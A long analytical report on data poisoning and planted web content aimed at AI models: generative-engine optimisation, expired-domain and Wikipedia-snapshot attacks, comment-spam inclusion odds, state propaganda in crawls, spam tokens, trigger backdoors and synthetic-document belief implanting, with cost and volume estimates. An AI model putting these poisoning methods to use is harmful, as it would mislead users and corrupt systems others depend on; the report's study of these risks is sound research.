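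A list in which a company ranks itself against its competitors is harder to judge. A reader of Shopify's website can see who wrote the list and discount it accordingly, but someone who gets the same ranking from a chatbot may not know where it came from, even though the page disclosed its author. The ranking itself may be opinion, which is neither true nor false. If the list implies that the company tested every product when it did not, the evidence is not authentic and the page fails. If it only gives the company's view of its competitors, the tests for manipulation do not settle the matter.

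**True posts by undisclosed employees** fail the disclosure test, and a legitimate change has to pass all four tests. This case shows most clearly why disclosure is needed. The posts would fit Wen and colleagues' description of benign actors, who keep their claims truthful and verifiable, even though the same paper treats undisclosed commercial influence as a serious risk. Readers give a Reddit post extra weight because they think its author has nothing to sell, and these posts mislead them about that even when everything said about the product is true.

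**Invented statistics** count as manipulation however good the product is. They are tempting because statistics may make a page more visible. The paper that named GEO tried adding them for this purpose, and Martinez points out that it did not strongly check whether they were true. Tang and colleagues found AI assistants citing an article that ranked one brand of quercetin, a plant compound sold as a supplement, first, with a "lung-clearing effect" said to be 87 per cent ahead. Such a specific figure sounds like a laboratory result even if nobody measured it.

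**An invented product** fails the first two tests even when the author is a researcher. Tang and colleagues began their study by paying a GEO vendor for two articles about a fictitious company. They argue that they could be certain an article was paid for only if they ordered it themselves, and that this was harmless because nobody could buy anything from the company. Germain's hot-dog championship has a similar defence. It seems better to call both manipulation, though neither would count if only intent mattered, and then ask whether they were justified. That depends on how much harm the false page could do, whether a safer method would have worked and how soon the author admitted the deception, none of which the tests cover.

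People publish **stories of well-behaved AI** because they worry that models learn how to behave partly from fiction about treacherous machines. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook sought about $5,000 for this effort, and has since released 5,000 machine-written novels about a friendly, helpful AI.

Experimental evidence supports the idea. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. When synthetic documents about AI behaving well in similar situations made up about 1 per cent of the training text, this rate fell to 9 per cent. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40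 to 6 per cent. Much of the difference remained after post-training.

But Tice and colleagues added the documents to their own training set. Silverbook's collections come to about a billion tokens, which would be only 0.01 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training set even if a developer kept all of them.

Silverbook states the purpose in the project's title. *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, a website that invites the public to generate stories about AI caring for animals and other beings, is less straightforward. The site says the stories will go on the open web to shape training data, and the organisers repeat this aim in *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, their appeal for contributors. But the site tells writers not to mention training data or the project in the stories, so a developer whose crawler collects one may not know its purpose.

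These tests don't give a clear answer in this case. The stories are fiction, so they make no factual claims to verify. They contain no commands, although their purpose is to change how a model behaves. The disclosure test applies only to commercial motives, and the organisers have none. Extending it to every attempt to influence a model would require a notice in each story. People who share the organisers' values would allow the stories if they judged by intent, but others might not. A group with the opposite values could also publish stories in the same way.

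## Whether planted text survives crawling and filtering

Planted stories, product lists and propaganda can change what a model learns only if they end up in its training set. The chance that a given piece does is its inclusion probability. A crawler has to save the page, text extraction has to keep the planted words, and the page has to pass the developer's filters. Most experiments on poisoning, the security term for corrupting training data, skip these steps because the researchers put the text into the training set themselves, as Tice and colleagues did with their documents about well-behaved AI. The few attempts to measure these steps suggest that planted text does get through, but rarely, and often for reasons its author did not foresee.

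### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early work looked for ways to make inclusion certain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two.

One attack applies to image collections, many of which are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can decide what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each a list of hundreds of millions of images. They bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

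Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which developers usually copy from periodic snapshots. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot copies an article before then, it keeps the vandalism permanently. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They estimated from past editing records that an attacker who timed edits well could get them into the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent. They did not test this by editing Wikipedia, and they acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

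They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain method, but found none. In one dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. This check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the paper had no hashes.

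The training text for language models has shifted from Wikipedia towards web crawls. Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In Dolma 3, a recent open training set, it accounts for only 0.067 per cent of the documents, while Common Crawl accounts for about 97 per cent. There is no trusted original of the web to compare a crawl against, and nobody reverts bad changes across the web as Wikipedia's editors do on their site. But someone who plants text on ordinary websites has to rely on the chance that a crawl will collect it and filtering will keep it.

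### The odds for a comment

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that probability for comments that bots post on other people's websites. They wrote it as a product:

P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

To estimate the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for signs of a comment system and found comments on 3.4 per cent. For the other two, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, a question and answer averaging 37.5 words, and ran the altered pages through the extraction program and filters behind Dolma 3. The table applies their results to a million crawled pages.

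| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the inserted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The rule-based filters drop pages from blocked addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. The language filters keep a page if a classifier gives it more than a 65 per cent chance of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. The quality filter is another classifier, with a different pass mark for each subject. Together, these three types of filter let through 5.5 per cent of the pages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). A filter for duplicates made no difference. The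 overall rate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent.

Graf and colleagues compare this with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase is present. Getting 250 documents into the final set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). Nearly all of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. A bot that skipped such pages would need to place only about 6,300 comments.

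The real number of pages would be higher for several reasons. The 3.4 per cent includes sites that require an account. In a separate, larger count, only 23 per cent of pages with comment systems let visitors post without one. If the same share applies here, a bot that never registers would have to try more than 800,000 pages. Graf and colleagues also started from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, whereas someone posting comments cannot know which pages the next crawl will visit. They posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate leaves out spam blockers that run on the site's server and moderators who delete comments before a crawler arrives.

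The filters did little to block planted text specifically. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5 per cent of pages passed with planted text, compared with 7.2 per cent with the original comments left in place. Most of the rejected pages would have failed anyway, many because they weren't in English, and a developer building a multilingual model wouldn't reject them for that reason. A page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia received a quality score almost 300 times the pass mark, because the classifier measures how a page is written, not whether it is true.

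The filters also score whole pages, so a short comment on a good page benefits from the text around it. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived. The survival rate did not rise significantly, probably because the comments were only a small part of the text being scored.

Their comparison with Wikipedia is less convincing. They point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But reaching that level would require commenting on every page that carries comments, which means about 71 million comments for a monthly Common Crawl release of about 2.1 billion pages. Each comment would also be far shorter than a typical encyclopedia article.

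These figures all come from one open pipeline. The large AI companies do not describe their pipelines in comparable detail, and their inclusion probabilities could be higher or lower.

### What drops out on the way

Anyone can pay to place an advertisement on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertising network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

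Some other crawlers run JavaScript, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with one. Most slots now filled, but usually with a frame loaded from another site, and the frame's words do not become part of the page's own text. Only 5.6 per cent of the slots added any text to the page. In the slots the researchers checked by hand, this text was topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code. They did not test sponsored articles, which a publisher places in the page itself and which a crawler would presumably read like any other article.

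Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o mini to paraphrase poisoned pages, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. The plain claim that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of documents. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2 per cent. In a third test, the harmful answers mostly survived, but the unusual trigger word attached to them survived in only 6.7 per cent of documents.

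Rewriting therefore defends well against backdoors that depend on an exact string, but poorly against advertising or propaganda in ordinary sentences. Rewriting the whole training set would lower the inclusion probability of a plain claim only from about 0.13 to 0.09 per cent.

### What Common Crawl has saved from state-linked sites

Graf and colleagues worked with text they had inserted themselves. In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published an audit of material already in Common Crawl, covering several Russian and Chinese operations.

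The largest increase was in pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that many researchers suspect of writing for chatbots. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a complete list of its pages for crawlers, which makes it easy to copy in bulk. Even so, the number of pages on the site grew much faster than the number in the archive. Forty thousand pages would also be only about one in 50,000 of the pages in a single monthly crawl.

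DFRLab considers it almost certain that this material will skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit doesn't justify that much confidence, because it shows only that the pages were available to developers, who may still filter them out.

To test whether a model had learned any archived propaganda, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training. If such a model can complete an article almost word for word from its opening, the article was very probably in its training data, usually more than once.

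One test used a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost verbatim. This is good evidence that state propaganda can pass a major developer's filters. RT was almost certainly writing for people rather than trying to influence chatbots, since it published the article less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Other websites may also have copied the text, so Llama may not have learned it from RT's own page.

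DFRLab also tested articles from RRN, a website run by a different Russian operation known as Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 RRN pages during 2023, but Llama could not complete any of the articles that DFRLab tried. DFRLab concludes, correctly, that pages in the archive are not guaranteed to be in the training data. Meta may well have filtered the site out. But Llama could also have trained on some RRN articles without being able to recite them, because models rarely memorise a passage that they have seen only once or twice.

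Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public-relations firms that circulates state media under other names. Its websites load their articles with JavaScript, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the text. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages by hand and found no article in any of them. Llama could not reproduce the articles.

The same websites also carry paid press releases, which do not depend on JavaScript. Llama reproduced almost word for word a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoting its documentary about the Iraq War. When given the names of companies in other releases, it supplied their phone numbers and web addresses. Press releases are meant to be copied, and the same text often appears on many sites, which makes a model more likely to memorise it. A model may therefore be more likely to learn an ordinary company announcement than the text of a secretly run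 news site.

DFRLab could not run the same test on the Pravda pages because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed, and few developers release base models of that size. Llama was already about two generations behind the leading systems at the time of the audit. The method also provides little evidence of how a chatbot would answer after post-training.

### State media in a filtered training set

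A training set that has already been filtered gives more direct evidence of what survives. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training sets built from Common Crawl, for pages from state media. They counted any outlet that a government owns, funds or heavily influences, so the term covers both RT and the BBC, although the BBC, unlike RT, is editorially independent.

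Researchers found 118 million state media pages in the English collection, or 58 million after removing copies that recur from one crawl to the next. State media made up only about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of each crawl, but the proportion of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

Much of the increase came from a fall in the number of pages from independent outlets, rather than from a propaganda drive. That number fell several-fold from late 2024, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. As a share of all English pages, controlled outlets went from about 0.14 per cent in 2013 to 0.18 per cent in 2025. The size of the increase also depends on how outlets are labelled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and that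 year the database they used moved the parent agency of Voice of America into the controlled group. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media makes up a far larger share of FineWeb-2 in languages with little other text online. It supplies 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets account for about three-fifths of each share. The figures for Russian and Chinese are only 1.0 and 0.2 per cent, because so much other text exists in those languages. A government trying to influence a model's output in Uyghur would face far less competing text than one targeting its output in English.

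Most of these outlets would publish the same articles if language models did not exist, so few of the 118 million pages are likely to be planted content. Still, the pages show that filters designed to remove badly written text leave professional propaganda in place, so a developer who wants to remove it has to exclude it by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a training set from which the developers tried to remove Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda network's websites. The developers knew of no earlier model built that way.

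### Gambling slogans in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Spam also appears in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which anyone can inspect. The day after the model's release in May 2024, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in it. Only three were expressions people might use in everyday conversation, according to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). The other 97 came from gambling or pornography, and the longest was an advertisement for free Japanese porn videos.

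A phrase can become a single token if it is common in the text used to build a model's vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, with a method called byte-pair encoding. A program breaks a large sample of text into bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the intended size, which is about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o.

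Suppose a betting site's slogan has four characters, ABCD. If AB is the most frequent pair at some point, it becomes a token. Later, AB followed by C may be the most frequent pair, and after that ABC followed by D. The full slogan becomes a token only if it occurs more often in the sample than the pairs left unmerged when the vocabulary is full.

The program normally splits the text at spaces first and never merges across a split. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole slogan can become one token, while an English slogan of several words cannot. Cai thought the English tokens seemed fine, but because of this difference, that is only weak evidence that the English text was cleaner.

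Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had a panel of experts label all of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The experts classed 219 as pornography and 459 as gambling, together about 41 per cent of the total. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of "more than 23%", which does not match these counts.) Zhang and colleagues found that spam of all types made up only 1 per cent of the long Chinese tokens of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17 per cent of DeepSeek's. These companies had much the same Chinese web to draw on, so the difference probably reflects how carefully each cleaned its text.

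Much of the spam came from pages that were not themselves spam. Spammers also insert advertisements into legitimate websites, and MIT Technology Review found the name of a Chinese porn site on an indexed page of the US National Institutes of Health. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese news page in mC4, an older open training set, that has mostly normal text but repeats one gambling phrase 67 times, mainly at the top and bottom. A filter that scores the whole page can easily let it through, as happened with Graf and colleagues' comments.

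Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o's vocabulary to estimate the amount of spam in its training data. Frequent tokens generally enter the vocabulary early, so a token's position roughly indicates how common it was. From the position of a Japanese porn actress's name, they estimated that pages connected with her made up about 0.5 per cent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into an open dataset at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name was at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's.

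The estimate is still uncertain because OpenAI has not released the data. When the researchers tested their method on mC4, which they could check by hand, it estimated that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14 per cent. They also report that the actress's name appears 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". But the two tokens are close together in the vocabulary, which implies that they were about equally common. The formula they cite multiplies frequency by length, so nearly all of the difference would come from the name having five characters and the greeting two.

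A token shows that a phrase was common in the sample used to build the vocabulary, but not that the model learned much about the phrase. Developers often build the vocabulary early, from text that they have filtered less thoroughly than the final training set. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation. It explained 44 per cent of the spam tokens successfully, compared with 88 per cent of normal Chinese tokens, and often failed even to repeat the spam tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary breaks the same phrases into smaller pieces, explained 72 per cent of them and repeated them all. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the phrases were in GPT-4o's pretraining data but not in the data for later stages of training.

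The spammers had been trying to deceive search engines, and there is no sign that they gained anything from having their text in the vocabulary. But the spam tokens have persisted in later models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, which documents the open models the company released in 2025, describes their vocabulary as an extension of GPT-4o's, and Zhang and colleagues found the same spam tokens in GPT-5.

Outsiders can examine the public weights of the open models for signs of which tokens were in their training data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* concludes that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. The argument relies partly on the size of the numbers the open model stores for each token. A reader objected that many other things affect those sizes, and that only controlled training experiments could settle the question.

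## How much planted text changes what a model learns

A planted page that survives filtering joins trillions of tokens of other text. Whether it has any effect depends partly on whether models respond to the number of planted documents or to their share of the training tokens, called the poison rate. If a fixed number is enough, a huge model takes no more planted text to influence than a small one, but if a fixed share is needed, the amount grows with the training set and the largest models are the hardest to influence. Experiments clearly support the fixed number for one simple behaviour. The evidence is more mixed for beliefs and brand preferences, which most people who plant content want to change.

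### A trigger learned from 250 documents

The main evidence for the number comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and repeated each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

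Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

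The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller models also made little difference.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned documents from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned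 ones the attack needed.

### Why a brand preference is harder to plant

The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot recommend a product or repeat a false claim. This is mainly because it used a made-up trigger, and no other text in the training set would train the model to respond to that trigger differently.

A simplified model shows why this matters. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text. Suppose n planted passages answer a question one way and N ordinary passages answer it another way. The probability of the planted answer then tends towards

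n / (n + N).

A made-up trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so N is zero and the ratio is 1, however much other text the training data contains. The number of poisoned documents still matters, because the model needs enough repetitions to learn the pattern. But if 100,000 ordinary passages discuss whether Boeing or Airbus makes the more reliable aircraft, adding 250 planted passages would bring the ratio to only about 0.25 per cent.

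A backdoor works only if the prompt contains the trigger, and someone asking which printer to buy won't type a secret phrase. Producing gibberish is also unusually simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, but the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

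### Boeing, Citroen and Pfizer

Graf and colleagues, who also estimated how many comments survive filtering, tested text closer to what a marketer would plant. They trained models on short texts that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers giving reasons such as comfort, cost or safety. They put 40 of these in the training text, repeating them as needed, and kept the other 20 for testing.

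The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens of filtered web text per parameter. After pretraining, Graf and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples of helpful and safe conversation that contained no planted text. They then tested which answer each model assigned a higher probability in pairs that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model with no preference between the companies would favour the planted one in about half the pairs.

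The table shows results for the largest model, which was trained on about 52 billion tokens. The planted texts were formatted as exchanges between a user and an assistant, and the insertion counts assume 50 tokens per text. Each shift is the difference, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size.

| Poison rate | Planted tokens | Approximate insertions | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
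|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 10,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 100,000 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 1 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The base model learned the preference even at the lowest rate of planted text, but post-training removed most of it. A hundredfold increase in planted text made no clear difference to how much remained. Each figure is based on only 60 test questions, so the remaining two or three points may be little more than noise.

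Plain prose lost even more of its effect in post-training. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked the texts as a conversation, texts planted at the 0.1 per cent rate shifted the base model by 18.2 points, but the shift after post-training was −0.3. With texts labelled simply as questions and answers, a shift of 2.2 points remained. Perhaps the effect of the labelled texts lasted better because they resembled the conversations in which the researchers tested the finished assistant. Most planted articles and product lists look more like the plain prose.

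Smaller models kept more of the preference after post-training. The 65-million-parameter model retained about 40 per cent of its shift at the highest rate, compared with less than 15 per cent for the two largest. If that trend continued, post-training would remove nearly all of the effect from a commercial model. But commercial models are hundreds of times larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained, and companies post-train them differently.

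### Printers, Texas and false medical articles

Graf and colleagues based their test on *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which found that planted beliefs did last. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned. The planted text was invented conversations that either favoured one product over a rival, such as HP printers over Epson, or stated a factual error. The conversations covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones.

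In post-training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on good answers, then trained them on pairs of better and worse ones. The poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers afterwards. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller and made up an area for each state to support this. A search engine or an atlas would contradict this answer, as would much ordinary web text.

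The result is less alarming than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues called an effect persistent if they could measure any difference from a clean model after post-training, which is a low bar. Their much lower figure of 0.001 per cent applies only to a gibberish trigger like the one Souly and colleagues used, and they never tested whether beliefs would take hold at that rate. They also had only about 4,000 distinct conversations for the comparisons, so they must have repeated each one hundreds of times to fill 0.1 per cent of the training set.

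Neither paper explains why the planted preferences lasted better in one set of models than in the other. Zhang and colleagues used larger models and a different post-training recipe, and either could explain the difference. Persistence also depended on what they planted, because in the same study their backdoor for getting dangerous instructions out of a model did not survive post-training.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used no trigger in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They put false medical articles into The Pile, a widely used open training set. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors.

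That is also the lowest rate in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but a share of the whole training set can be misleading when the subject is narrow. Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Words connected with depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A batch of false articles that is tiny compared with the whole set could therefore make up much of what a model reads about a rarely mentioned drug. In the formula above, both n and N would be small. Similarly, planted text promoting an obscure product would make up a larger share of what a model reads about its subject than the same amount of text attacking Boeing.

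### Number or share?

Graf and colleagues' base models offer some support for the view that the number of planted texts matters more than their rate. The 65-million-parameter model, at a 0.01 per cent rate, was trained on about 5,200 planted texts, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model, at a tenth of that rate, was trained on about 5,700, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. When the rate stayed at 0.001 per cent, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as many planted texts.

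But the larger models in these experiments were also trained on more text, so the results mix the effects of model size and amount of training text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Hubble* by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both training sets, some once and others up to 256 times.

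With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model remembered the material less well after training on the larger dataset, so more clean text diluted the inserted text. But the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. If a developer enlarges the model and its training set together, these effects could roughly cancel out. That would help explain why a near-constant number of documents worked across Souly and colleagues' models. It can't be the whole explanation, because extra clean text made little difference to their gibberish trigger even when the model stayed the same size.

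Commercial developers have exceeded the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Wei and colleagues mention that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the ratio in Souly and colleagues' main experiments. Dilution probably matters more in such a model than Souly and colleagues' results suggest.

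Whether the effect depends on the number of planted texts or their share of the training data makes a large practical difference. In Graf and colleagues' largest run, a poison rate of 0.001 per cent took only about 10,000 insertions. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, the same rate would take 100 million planted tokens, or two million comments of 50 tokens each. About 10,000 insertions might still be enough for the bigger set if the number matters, but someone would need nearly 200 times as many if the share matters.

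These are comments that have already survived filtering. At the 0.13 per cent inclusion probability estimated earlier, an attacker would have to try to comment on nearly 8 million pages to get 10,000 comments into the training set, and on about 1.5 billion to get two million in. A large spam operation might manage 8 million pages, but 1.5 billion is most of the pages in a monthly Common Crawl release. Even then, the effect in Graf and colleagues' experiment was an 11-point shift that mostly disappeared in post-training.

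The share does matter for a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much corrupted text harms a model's general ability to predict clean text. In their experiments, the relative increase in perplexity followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. They prove that if the best weights change smoothly as poison is added, a should normally be 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage grows only with the square of that distance. Twice the poison would then do four times the damage.

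Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training length. They suggest the smooth approximation fails because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language. They used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies and measured overall quality, so the formula does not predict how many pages it would take to change a particular belief.

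### How models learn and forget facts

Dilution can weaken a planted claim even if no other page contradicts it, because models forget. Each training step adjusts the weights to fit a new batch of text, and some of these adjustments undo what the model learned from earlier batches. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that this forgetting follows a power law. The model loses most of what it gained soon after reading a fact, and the rest more slowly. When a fact keeps reappearing, the model can learn it faster than it forgets it. In a larger training set, the same number of copies are further apart, so the model forgets more between them.

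How much a model memorises planted text also depends on when the text appears in training. Wei and colleagues tested this with several 1-billion-parameter models. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was not memorised by the finished model, while text that appeared only in the last quarter was memorised more than the same text spread over the whole of training. People who plant pages on the web can't control when a model is trained on them. Many developers also save their most carefully selected text for the end of pretraining, and that text is less likely to include a stray comment.

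*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* reports that models forget facts more slowly when they read paraphrases than when they read exact duplicates. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on many rewordings of made-up people's biographies, then asked it about these people, giving only their names. At high levels of repetition, it answered more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. Rewording seems to teach a model a fact it can use to answer other questions, rather than just how to complete one sentence.

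This does not always work. Training on rewordings of questions from a standard exam did not help the models answer the originals. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, counts how often the text mentions the people and things involved in each fact. It found that frequency alone does not determine what models learn and forget. When a fact first appears and how the text refers to its subject may also matter.

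A model can learn the made-up biographies from very little text when nothing else in its training data contradicts them. One described Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, and no other page gave her a different birthplace. After training on only 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail with nearly perfect accuracy if the prompt contained most of the rest. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name, as a real user's question probably would, so storing a fact about an invented person is easier than recalling it in answer to an ordinary question.

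### Fine-tuning on invented documents

Models can acquire false beliefs much deeper than a slight preference for Boeing. Researchers create such beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning, partly to test how a model behaves when it believes something untrue. They have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true, then continue training a finished model on them.

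In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on documents that presented false claims as true. They tested 24 claims, and for each they usually trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. One set described a world in which bakers bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. The researchers checked whether models used such claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing the software for a smart oven. They also had a second model argue against the claims over several turns.

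The models applied most of the plausible claims to related problems and defended them in debates. Asking them to think for longer made little difference. The models were less consistent about claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

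False beliefs usually began to appear after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed more. The probability the model assigned to a claim before this training predicted fairly well whether it would adopt the claim. Documents that stated the claim directly and agreed with one another worked better than vague or inconsistent ones, and looking realistic mattered much less. Varying the documents made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved its use of the claim in other contexts.

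Slocum and colleagues paid only about $80 to generate each set of 40,000 documents, and estimated that a less expensive model could do it for $16. Planting a false belief in a commercial chatbot may not cost the same, because fine-tuning a model on documents differs in several ways from having it encounter scattered pages during pretraining.

Planted text is much more concentrated in Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning sets than it would be in a full training set. Half of the documents in those sets concerned the false claim, and the other half were ordinary web pages. In a ten-trillion-token training set, the same 20 million synthetic tokens would make up 0.0002 per cent of the text, mixed in with any pages that gave the correct baking temperature.

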